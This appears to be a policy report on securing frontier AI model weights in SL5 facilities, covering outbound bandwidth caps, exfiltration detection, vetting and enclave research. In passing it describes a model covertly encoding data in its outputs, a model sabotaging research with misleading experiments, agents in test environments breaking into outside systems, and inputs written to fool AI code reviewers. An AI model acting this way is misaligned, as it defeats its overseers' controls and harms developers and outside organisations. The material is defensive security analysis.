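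The weights arrive encrypted, and the host can pass them on but not read them. The accelerator first blocks the host's access to part of its memory and then decrypts the weights there. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. If these steps happened in a different order, the host might briefly be able to copy readable data. The links between accelerators also need encryption, because otherwise someone in the building could tap a cable and record the gradients.

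Only signed code may run on the accelerators, including the small programs for individual operations such as multiplying two matrices. But signatures alone are not enough, because an attacker could combine approved operations in a harmful way. For example, if one operation copies data between parts of memory and another sends the contents of an output area to a user, a compromised host could copy the weights into the output area and send them out as if they were an answer.

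Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or engineers could combine many operations into one larger program and verify that it cannot leak data. The second method does not require the chipmaker's help but may complicate the software. The task force does not yet know whether either would be practical for training or interpretability research, where the sequence of operations may change often.

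The compute cores and memory also need protection against physical tampering, since they contain readable weights. The chip might erase its secrets if it detects someone trying to open it. The developer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the host cannot read the protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Commercial accelerators do not yet meet all of these requirements.

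### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a narrower design, in which purpose-built SL5 facilities protect trained models and use them for inference. RAND believes developers can build such a facility today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged SL5 still out of reach. The smaller task probably accounts for much of the difference, because a facility that only runs finished models doesn't need many of the features that make training hard to secure.

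The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and controls how data passes between them, so an attacker who breaks into one part does not automatically gain access to the others. For example, the part that receives users' questions does not need the weights, so a fault in the software that reads those questions would not necessarily expose the weights.

RAND's design uses data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software attack can make data flow backwards. Inference needs traffic in both directions, so a facility can use one diode for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers, with separate checks on each path. Because the receiver cannot signal that a message arrived damaged, the sender has to include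 extra data for correcting errors or send everything more than once. A diode also doesn't limit how much data travels in the permitted direction, so an outgoing diode without further controls could still carry the weights out.

RAND's design adds formally verified protocols for messages between the parts of the system. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program follows its specification for every possible input. Testing can cover only a small sample, since even a 100-byte message can take more than 10²⁴⁰ different forms. A proof covers all of them, but only if the specification is right and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Proofs are also difficult for large programs, and engineers may have to redo them when the code changes. These difficulties are a good reason for RAND's emphasis on minimal features, and they help explain why the design suits inference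 better than training, where researchers keep changing the code.

| | SL5 weight enclave | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Work with the weights | Training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability | Inference |
| Software | New code allowed after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Data transfer | Controlled interface with an outbound cap | One-way links and verified protocols, with limited connectivity |
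| When it could be ready | 2028 or 2029 is the target | Construction could begin with existing technology, according to RAND |

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its next step would be detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that the technology is ready still needs to be tested in a complete facility.

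Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young reached another design with similar limits in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). Using STPA, a method from safety engineering, they started from the losses the data centre had to prevent, then removed every process step and feature it could do without. The resulting data centre has fixed software and no networking, accepts only restricted physical inputs and needs very few people on site. Its users have to tolerate delays and downtime, which would be acceptable for some analysis of stored documents but not for a public chatbot or for researchers who need quick answers.

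Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit. This challenges the SL5 draft, which adds requirements to a general catalogue of controls, partly so that organisations already using the catalogue can adopt them more easily. Comer and Young's slides include no measurements of how much security the special-purpose design gains. Still, a facility with fewer functions has fewer parts to defend, and the SL5 enclave already partly follows this principle by keeping out unnecessary software.

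A developer could use both designs, training the model in an SL5 enclave and keeping copies of the finished model in RAND-style facilities elsewhere. Inference could then run at several sites, but this would not help with training one model across them.

### Cost and lead time

Published cost estimates are very rough. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. He expects the government to own them and public-private partnerships to run them, much as at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. He does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips, buildings and power that any large AI data centre needs, so his estimate doesn't show how much more a developer would pay for SL5.

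Nevo also believes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most capable AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by leading states. He calls for a study of whether government and commercial buildings could be retrofitted. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank analysis, including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper, and some features are possible only then. An owner could perhaps add fences, alarms and better doors to an existing data centre. Shielding a hall full of working machines or building a continuous barrier around its pipes and ducts would be much harder.

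Owners cannot retrofit security features to the chips, so a developer has to negotiate them before the chipmaker sends the design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that a customer cannot influence a chip's design afterwards. A developer that misses one generation of chips may have to wait for the next, even if its building is ready.

Nevo would start with small government pilot facilities that can run models but not pre-train them. These would test the security technology, train staff and handle sensitive government work. They could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovers only after training that it needs SL5 protection. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's proposal, also recommended in 2026 that guidelines for protecting weights be tested in a government facility. Small pilots would provide evidence about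 doors, shielding, staffing and inference, but not about whether a site large enough for pre-training can meet the same requirements.

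## How does a limit on outgoing data keep the weights inside?

The outbound cap works because the weights are far larger than most of what people need from a model. If all connections out of a weight enclave can together carry at most R bits per second, then sending out a full copy of the weights takes at least

time = size of the weights in bits / R

This minimum holds however skilled the thief is, and whether or not anyone notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data centre that sends out only 10 gigabytes. A thief can have stolen at most 10 gigabytes from it over the network, which would be 0.5% of the example model's weights.

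The example model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home internet connection, sending them out would take 1.6 × 10¹³ / 10⁸ = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. At 10 kilobits per second, it would take 51 years.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. The example model uses 16 bits per weight, and many models still work well at 4 bits, which would cut each transfer time to a quarter. The developer should therefore base the calculation on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief. That copy may get smaller, since some researchers are looking for more compressible forms of model weights.

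| Outgoing rate | Time for the full 2 TB | Time at 4 bits per weight | Output tokens per second at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 5.9 million |
| 17 Mbit/s | 11 days | 2.7 days | 1 million |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 59,000 |
| 10 kbit/s | 51 years | 13 years | 590 |

The last column assumes 17 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues used a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and identifying one of them takes log₂(100,277) ≈ 16.6 bits. Sending a token as ordinary text would take about 32 bits.

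The cap has to apply to the enclave as a whole. If a hundred machines each had their own 1 Mbit/s connection, an intruder who controlled them all could send a hundredth of the weights through each and finish in 44 hours. Several enclaves with the same model cause a similar problem because each has its own cap. An intruder in four enclaves with caps of 1 Mbit/s each could send out the weights in 46 days instead of 185.

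### How low should the cap be?

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a cap on outgoing data, but tell developers to choose one based on the model's size and the expected attacker, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long.

A developer can also set the cap by dividing the size of the weights by the time it wants a theft to take. Suppose it wants even a copy at 4 bits per weight to take five years to leave, because the attackers SL5 is meant to stop may work for years. The cap would then be 4 × 10¹² bits / (1.58 × 10⁸ seconds) ≈ 25,000 bits per second. At that rate the enclave could send about 1,500 tokens per second, or roughly 90 replies of 1,000 tokens every minute. This might be enough for a small research group, but sending a single 2-terabyte gradient would take 20 years.

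An intruder who has taken over the enclave's computers could switch off a limit that exists only in software. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, therefore proposes outgoing cables that physically cannot carry data above a low rate. Optical splitters would copy the signal to several independent monitors. Some of these could be made using unusual processes, so that one hidden flaw would be unlikely to disable them all. The monitors would also have to account for information carried by the timing of messages, which a simple count of bits would miss.

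The SL5 draft adds checks such as keeping an account of the data sent, looking for hidden messages and comparing traffic with its usual pattern. The underlying NIST control also requires the developer to test regularly whether data can be exfiltrated.

### Why serving many users conflicts with a low cap

A service that produces one million tokens per second needs 17 Mbit/s for its answers. An intruder who could use that whole connection would need about 11 days to copy out the example model's weights, or less than three if they were compressed. Any cap low enough to prevent this would also cut off users. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their approach assumes that a covered model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they require other controls where it isn't.

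The public can't use a model on the SL5 Network, which makes a low cap much more practical. Suppose 1,000 employees each receive a 1,000-token reply every minute. The replies total about 17,000 tokens per second, or 0.28 Mbit/s, and at that rate the full weights would take 1.8 years to leave. But the draft's main use case is automated AI research. If 10,000 copies of the model each write 100 tokens per second and all the text leaves the enclave, the traffic equals that of the public service.

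Greenblatt compared a model's size with the total amount of text it would write over its lifetime. A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a given computing budget, which would be 20 trillion tokens for the example model. He expected a developer's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, because beyond that point it would be better to spend more on training a better model. Most of the tokens processed in use would be input, which doesn't have to leave the site.

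If the example model writes 20 trillion tokens, its output comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, about 21 times the size of the weights. A limit on total output would then not be enough without heavy compression. The ratio is higher for smaller models that developers train for unusually long to make them cheap to run, because they have fewer weights and write more text. Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful layer of defence. He stressed that he was not a security expert and that the most important data were private.

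### Reducing the output that has to leave

The simplest remedy is to send less data, for example by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside or sending out only short research plans, as the SL5 draft suggests. If nine tenths of what the model writes is reasoning, keeping it inside cuts the traffic of the million-token service from 17 to 1.7 Mbit/s. Sending out the weights at the lower rate would take 109 days instead of 11. If the model answers 10,000 test questions, a program in the enclave can grade the answers and send out only the score. When the model writes several answers and picks the best, the others can stay inside.

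Developers can also compress the remaining text. In Greenblatt's scheme, a small model whose theft the developer could tolerate runs both inside and outside the enclave, and both copies make the same predictions about each next token of the answer. Arithmetic coding uses the inside copy's predictions to compress the text and the outside copy's to recover it. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, sending that token takes about −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, about 0.015 bits for 99%, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

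Rinberg and colleagues measured how well this works on conversations between people and chatbots. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed the text to 18% of its original size, measured in bits per token as above. Adding small adapters trained on particular topics reduced this to 9%, or 10% when a program had to choose the adapter from the user's question alone. At 10%, the million-token service needs 1.7 Mbit/s. These results are all well over 1 bit per token, while Greenblatt had hoped for about 0.1. His scheme would also train the two models to resemble each other, which might close some of the gap.

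On a set of competition mathematics problems, asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible reduced the answer to between 3.4% and 3.9% of its original size. The rewriting loses some of the original text, and the experiments didn't test whether the shorter answers were still clear or useful as explanations.

In the most extreme version, the large model sends only yes-or-no answers. A small model outside the enclave attempts a problem, asks ten questions about its solution and then revises it. The large model can run its own copy of the small one to predict the questions, so only ten bits have to leave. A 10 kbit/s cap would allow 1,000 such exchanges per second. Rinberg and colleagues tested this with two Anthropic models, Haiku (small) and Opus (large). Of the problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus could solve, the method corrected 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and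 7% to 38% on harder ones.

Haiku could achieve much of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19% of the problems on a test of school mathematics, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%. Opus was also given the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use. The experiment shows that ten bits can help a weaker model check its work, but a researcher who needs the full ability of the confined model would lose most of it this way.

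Compression also has practical problems. The two copies of the small model must make exactly the same predictions, and tiny rounding differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. Addresses and other delivery information also count towards the cap. In Greenblatt's example, a message contains ten tokens for each of 128 users. At 0.1 bits per token, the text takes only about 128 bits, while the addressing information in an ordinary internet packet takes at least 320. He therefore suggests designing a more compact protocol.

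### Checking that the outputs are genuine

If the cap has to be high, the developer can try to keep an intruder from using most of it. A simple approach, proposed in the forum post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, is to have a language model measure how predictable each outgoing message is and to block the improbable ones. This would stop someone from sending the weights as long strings of numbers, but it is much weaker against data hidden in normal-looking sentences.

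*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter test. The server picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The random numbers come from a seed, so another server with the same weights, input and seed should pick the same tokens. An intruder who changes the tokens to hide data in them will cause mismatches.

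In this design, a secure log records every input, output and seed. A separate, trusted server then checks a random sample. It already has the complete answer, so it can check all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one, which is considerably more efficient. This server needs the weights, so under the SL5 draft it would also have to be in a weight enclave.

The match is never perfect, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. About 2% of tokens in the experiments could change for this reason. The verifier has to accept these alternatives, so an intruder could use them to hide data. The researchers measured how much by counting the acceptable tokens at each position. A position with only one acceptable token can carry no hidden information, while two acceptable tokens allow at most one bit and four allow at most two. These counts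 give an upper limit on how much data any method could hide in output that the verifier accepts.

The team tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. An intruder who could otherwise have removed a one-terabyte model in a day, through traffic of 1,000 gigabytes a day, would need more than 200 days. If the same percentage held for the example model, the million-token service would leak at most 85 kbit/s, and the full weights would take about six years to leave. That is a large extrapolation, since the example model has more than 30 times as many parameters as the largest one tested.

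The false alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues report less than 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their list of contributions. If the rate is per token, a service that generates a million tokens per second and checks all of them would have 100 false alarms per second even at 0.01%.

A developer therefore needs to combine evidence from many answers before raising an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, designed a running score for this purpose. The score starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies it by

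1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, but four suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to more than 900.

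The full method averages seven such scores, each defining a suspicious mismatch differently, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving equipment stay similar to those used to estimate q. A developer that changes its software may have to estimate q again.

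Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each attack. It detected every attack by an intruder who did not know the random seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. They also tried the 2025 team's token test, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. This setup missed all of those attacks and flagged every honest stream. The 2025 team had not proposed this use and had left developers to decide how to combine the evidence.

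Protecting the seeds is worthwhile because an intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch. When attacks hid about 0.03 bits of data per token, the monitor detected all of them on one model and none on another. If the million-token service leaked undetected at that rate, extracting the full weights would take about 17 years, or four years at 4 bits per weight.

Verification can't catch a leak if the model itself is hiding the data in its outputs. A model that leaked information through its choice of words would produce the same words when the trusted server repeated the calculation, so the outputs would match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their claims. The hard cap still limits such a leak, because it applies to all outgoing bits.

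Greenblatt suggests another way to make gradual theft harder. Many of a model's internal units can swap places, together with their connections, without changing its answers. If the developer rearranged them regularly, pieces of the weights stolen on different days would not fit together without extra work.

### What developers do now

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. Its report on these safeguards lists "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures that protect the weights from non-state attackers. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) also describes the limits as a way to stop anyone from stealing the complete weights. Anthropic said at the time that it expected to lower the limits until it was very difficult to remove the weights before someone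 noticed, which suggests that they were not yet that low.

These controls are meant to give the security team more time to detect a theft, whereas the SL5 cap should keep the weights inside even if nobody detects the attempt. Anthropic also serves the public, so it can't reduce its outgoing traffic to a few kilobits per second. If it needed 17 Mbit/s for a model like the example, an intruder using the whole connection could copy the weights in about 11 days, so staff would have at most that long to find the intruder.

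Anthropic may have tightened its limits in the 17 months since then. Its staff have continued to work on the problem, including Keri Warr, who co-authored the 2025 verification study and both 2026 papers, on compressing outputs and on combining evidence. But this research doesn't establish which methods Anthropic or its competitors use in late 2026.

### Secrets that are small enough to get out

A cap that makes the weights take decades to steal may delay the theft of a short text by only a few seconds. At 10 kbit/s, a 3-kilobyte description of a new training method takes 2.4 seconds to leave. The 2.6-gigabyte adapter for the example model would take 24 days, so a developer that wants to protect adapters needs a lower cap than the weights alone would require. Output checks don't solve this either. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a leak too slow for stealing weights can still carry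 small secrets.

Algorithmic ideas are especially hard to confine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these ideas don't exist as single digital files. Parts of the same idea may be in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the minds of the staff, and a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal it. Since researchers write their training code outside the weight enclave, many of these ideas never pass through the outbound cap. The air gap around the SL5 Network makes it harder to send them out electronically, but staff still leave the site knowing them.

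RAND identified 44 ways to steal such ideas and defined five security levels for protecting them, separate from the levels for weights. The main defence it proposes is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or systems have the complete idea. For example, one team might know how the training data are selected and another how the weights are updated. At the two highest levels, protection could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Such measures would interfere with the open discussion that researchers rely on, and RAND leaves each developer to decide which ideas are important enough to justify them.

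## How do people and AI agents do research on weights they cannot reach directly?

On an SL5 Network, researchers send programs to the weights and get small results back. They write each program outside the weight enclave, and it runs inside only after the developer has tested and signed it. This keeps the weights off people's workstations, but it largely replaces the quick trial and error of ordinary research with runs that have to be planned and scheduled in advance.

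### One experiment, from office to enclave

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to know whether the example model can tell a safety test from ordinary use. She collects 10,000 prompts, half from tests and half from real conversations. Her program will fit a probe for each of the model's 100 layers. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score, v · h + b, from the layer's activation h and classifies the prompt as a test if the score is positive. If a layer's probe classifies new prompts far more accurately than chance, that layer contains information about whether the prompt is a test.

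The researcher writes the program in her office and debugs it on a small model, where she can try out ideas quickly. Thiergart and colleagues set much stricter rules for the enclave. Its machines run only software on an approved list, and each item needs a cryptographic signature and testing thorough enough to guard against an attacker with the resources of a state.

The draft leaves the details of the testing to the developer. A reviewer would presumably check that the program does what the researcher claims, that its output can't exceed a stated size, and that it can't copy weights into that output. Changing even one character of the program afterwards invalidates the signature. The program can still read its prompts and settings from a separate file, so it helps if the researcher puts anything she may want to vary in that file.

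Inside the enclave, the program runs the model on every prompt and keeps the activations for the last token, which take up 5 megabytes per prompt, or 50 gigabytes in total. Sending these out would take about 185 days at 25,000 bits per second, the cap at which even a compressed copy of the weights would take five years to send. The program therefore fits the probes inside the enclave and sends out 100 accuracy figures, which total 200 bytes and take less than a tenth of a second to send.

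Suppose the figures show 99% accuracy in the very first layer, which is suspicious because that layer has barely begun to process the text. Perhaps most of the test prompts end with a question mark. In an interactive session she could find out within a minute by looking at a few examples, but Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the enclave. Such a session would let her, or an intruder using her account, run any command next to the weights. She can check the punctuation outside the enclave, where she has the prompts. But if the cause is in the activations, she has to write another program and wait for approval again.

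### Two-person rules and staff vetting

Some operations also need approval from two people. The developer decides which ones, but Thiergart and colleagues want the rule to focus on covered models and the keys that protect them. For an operation on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian with the highest internal clearance. Copying the weights to a drive for another site would surely need two approvals. If every run of an approved program did too, custodians would spend much of their time approving probes, so the developer has a strong reason to apply the rule more narrowly.

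Cryptography can enforce the rule. In a simple scheme, each custodian holds one of two random-looking keys, k₁ and k₂. The system combines them bit by bit to get the key that unlocks the weights, k = k₁ ⊕ k₂. Neither k₁ nor k₂ alone reveals anything about k.

A rule like this helps most when vetting is unreliable. Suppose a developer has 20 custodians and a foreign service has a 1% chance of recruiting each one. If these chances are independent, the service has about an 18% chance of recruiting at least one custodian but only a 1.7% chance of recruiting two or more. A service that knows it needs two will try harder to recruit a second, so the real benefit is smaller.

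The draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. They are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitoring is more intensive at higher levels.

| Level | Additional vetting | Obligations in the access agreement |
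|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | None specified beyond the form and baseline checks | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | None specified in the draft | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Accepting two-person authorisation; giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

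Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a SenL-4 employee or a chip supplier's technician, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the developer logs everything they do. Since the San Francisco office is a Red Zone, the researcher would need either SenL-5 clearance or an escort all day. If the developer clears the whole research staff to SenL-5, that level will no longer be limited to the few people who look after the weights. A later version may need separate rules for offices and for halls with enclave machines.

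Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is adequate for SL5, because a company can't search government intelligence files. The draft lists government contracts, information sharing and new legal powers as possible remedies. It doesn't settle how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois permit the monitoring. In *Security*, the standard's lead author says that foreign citizens make up a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff, that some are perhaps irreplaceable, and that US government clearances take too long for the industry.

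A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent Security Without Exclusion*. The article also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, before the industry objected. Such a ban would make vetting simpler, but a developer might lose many of its researchers.

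### Screening what comes in

The researcher's 5,000 real conversations come from outside the SL5 Network, so they go through the staging area first. This rule covers anything a model might read, including training examples, test questions, code, configuration files, images and sound. Thiergart and colleagues advise stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data and the code that runs the data centre.

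Even effective screening can quarantine many harmless files and miss some poisoned ones. Suppose a developer brings in a million files, ten of them poisoned, and uses a detector that catches 90% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The detector quarantines nine poisoned files and about 1,000 harmless ones, and misses one poisoned file. A stricter threshold might catch that file, but reviewers would have more harmless files to read.

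A capable attacker would also test the poisoned files against likely detectors before sending them, so a detector's results on known attacks are weak evidence of how well it will catch new ones. The task force says today's best methods are not sufficient against sophisticated attackers. The draft requires developers to invest in better detection but acknowledges that the breakthroughs may not come. It also warns of inputs written to mislead AI systems that review code. A developer that relied on such a system to approve programs for the enclave could sign an attacker's code.

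### What this changes for interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually code interactively and like to keep large sets of activations to explore later. The enclave rules out interactive coding, and the cap keeps most of the activations inside. Researchers can instead use a fixed set of approved tools, do more of the analysis within the enclave, or study smaller models outside it.

Approved tools could support a surprising number of current methods. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) surveyed 20 interpretability methods in *OrigaMI* and found that eight access points in each layer were enough for all of them. Their system provides 15 small programs for the calculations. A researcher writes a short recipe that names a program, the layers it should act on and any condition for using it. For example, one recipe checks the activation at layer 12 for a certain pattern and, if the pattern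 is present, adds a "refuse" signal at layers 15 to 23.

The system compiles the recipes into the model's normal operation before it starts serving requests, and it rejects any recipe that names an unregistered program or an access point the model doesn't have. In tests of ten tools on four language models, the extra running time was negligible. Blum and colleagues built this for speed and convenience, but the same structure would suit an enclave, since a security team could examine the 15 programs once and then approve recipes fairly quickly. The enclave would still have to limit the output, because a tool that reads activations is an obvious way to smuggle data out. Approved programs can also be harmful in combination.

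Fixed tools are limiting because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they see something odd. A viewer with menus for choosing a prompt and a layer might help without breaking the ban on interactive coding. At 25,000 bits per second, however, each 100-kilobyte chart would take 32 seconds to reach a screen outside the enclave.

More of the analysis could also happen inside the site. A signed program could search terabytes of activations overnight and report the ten most unusual patterns. The covered model could even direct the search and write a one-page summary, as long as it used only approved tools, since any new code it wrote would need the same approval as anyone else's. People would then depend on the model's account of its own internals, which is a poor way to study whether the model is trustworthy unless they can check the account with separate tools.

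Checking programs before submission would reduce the number of wasted submissions. *MURANO* (2026) describes a system in which researchers build interpretability experiments from standard steps. The software can check whether each step will have the inputs it needs without running the experiment. This catches errors such as a missing file or a misspelt name, but not a poorly conceived experiment.

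Outside the enclave, researchers can do whatever they like with smaller models, but it is unclear how much of what they find also holds for the large one. Many researchers already study smaller models for reasons other than security. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%. Much better open models were available by then. They suspect that the engineering needed for large models was part of the reason, so a slow approval process might well push researchers toward smaller models too.

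Small models are still good for developing a method. The researcher could refine her probe on one for a month, then bring the finished version into the enclave as a signed tool. But a small model may not distinguish tests from ordinary use at all, in which case she has to start with the large one.

### When the model does the research

The SL5 rules also have to allow for research by AI agents. The covered model stays in the enclave even when it works as an agent, and most of the experiments it writes run on confined machines in the wider network.

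Suppose the covered model is looking for a better way to train language models. People or programs in the wider network send it requests through the enclave's interface. The model writes a program of perhaps 10 kilobytes that trains a small model with a new method. The program runs on a confined machine, the results go back into the enclave, and the model plans its next experiment.

This arrangement preserves much of the speed of automated research because people do not have to review every program in full, which would be impractical. If 1,000 copies of the model each wrote one program an hour and a reviewer could check 20 a day, the developer would need 1,200 reviewers. Programs that have to run next to the covered model's weights, such as a new method for fine-tuning it, still need full human review, so people will have to choose which of those experiments are worth reviewing.

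Keeping the weights in the enclave leaves three other risks. The model's programs contain its research ideas, which may be as valuable to a competitor as the model itself, and these programs pass through a less protected part of the network. A confined machine runs code that nobody has fully checked, so a flaw in its confinement could give that code access to other research systems. The model could also sabotage the research by writing experiments that run normally but give misleading results.

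In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in their test environments had broken into the systems of outside organisations. An air gap would make such an attack much harder, but these cases show that developers can't simply assume experimental machines are confined.

### How could outside evaluators get access?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators today have black-box access, which means they can send a model questions and see its answers but not its internals. They usually do this over the internet, which an SL5 Network rules out, so they would have to come to a Red Zone or give the developer a test program to bring in through staging.

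In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that black-box tests can miss dangerous abilities. They propose three levels of access for evaluators. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information about the model. AL2 adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and substantial information about how the developer built and tested the model. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information about it.

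None of this requires handing over the weights. An evaluator at AL3 could send approved programs to the enclave, fine-tune a copy of the model there and receive only the test scores. Charnock and colleagues point to similar arrangements in other industries, where inspectors pass a background check and then read documents in a room on the company's premises, accompanied by staff. An isolated site could offer the same arrangement, with a terminal in place of the documents.

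Code approval could make evaluations less independent. If the developer has to read an evaluator's program before signing it, the developer learns what the test is and could prepare the model for it. A clean team might help by reviewing and signing the code without showing it to the people who train the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses this term for staff who see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

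One way the draft saves bandwidth is by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, but this would make evaluations worse. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators use this reasoning to tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to, and to spot dangerous plans. The developer would need to let evaluators read the reasoning inside the site or set aside part of the bandwidth cap for it.

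Time may be the tightest constraint. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If vetting an evaluator and approving a program took five working days, that schedule would leave no time for the evaluation. A US framework, developed by a group under the National Security Agency, provides for the government to have access for up to thirty days before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Thirty days would leave room for a few rounds of approval. A developer could also vet a standing group of evaluators and approve their usual tools before the model is finished.

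### How much slower is the research?

No one seems to have published measurements of how much an SL5 enclave, or a comparable secure facility, slows AI research. The nearest evidence comes from systems that run experiments on a remote model to reduce costs.

NNsight, software by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, turns an experiment into a file and sends it to a shared server called NDIF. The server runs the experiment together with the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The team timed a standard experiment, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations and see how the answer changes, on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Using the remote server added roughly the same delay at every model size. For models with about 3 billion parameters or more, it was faster than using the researchers' own machine. Researchers also didn't have to wait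 for the weights to load, because the server had already loaded them.

In the team's comparison, NDIF was much faster than Petals, a system that sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back to the server, because NDIF edits them on the server. Moving the analysis to the weights can therefore save time as well as bandwidth. By 2021, Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon for studying models on a remote cluster, but it let researchers run arbitrary code, which an enclave would not allow.

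So distance is not the main cost. The time spent waiting for approval probably is, and neither system has anything like it. If a researcher needs r minutes to run an experiment and think about the result, approval takes a minutes, and a fraction f of experiments need new code, then the average time per experiment is

r + f × a

With r = 15 minutes and no approval, a researcher can do 32 experiments in an eight-hour day. If every experiment needs a four-hour approval, the number drops to about two. If approved tools are enough for nine experiments in ten, so that only one in ten needs approval, the number rises to 12. Cutting the approval time to half an hour as well raises it to almost 27. These inputs are invented, and a researcher can do other work while waiting, but they suggest the loss could range from severe to modest, depending on how good the tools are and how quickly the reviewers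 work.

People who expect developers to reject such rules have a reasonable case. A company that isolates its best model while competitors don't will fall behind if its research slows by half. It could aim for SL3, a much easier target. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that developers could introduce within six to 12 months. The pressure would also be greatest when SL5 matters most, because a few months' delay would set a company back further once AI systems do much of the research. The standard's lead author accepts part of this argument. In her talk she warned that the extreme compartmentalisation of information typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to be near a data centre. The draft standard lets them work from remote offices instead.

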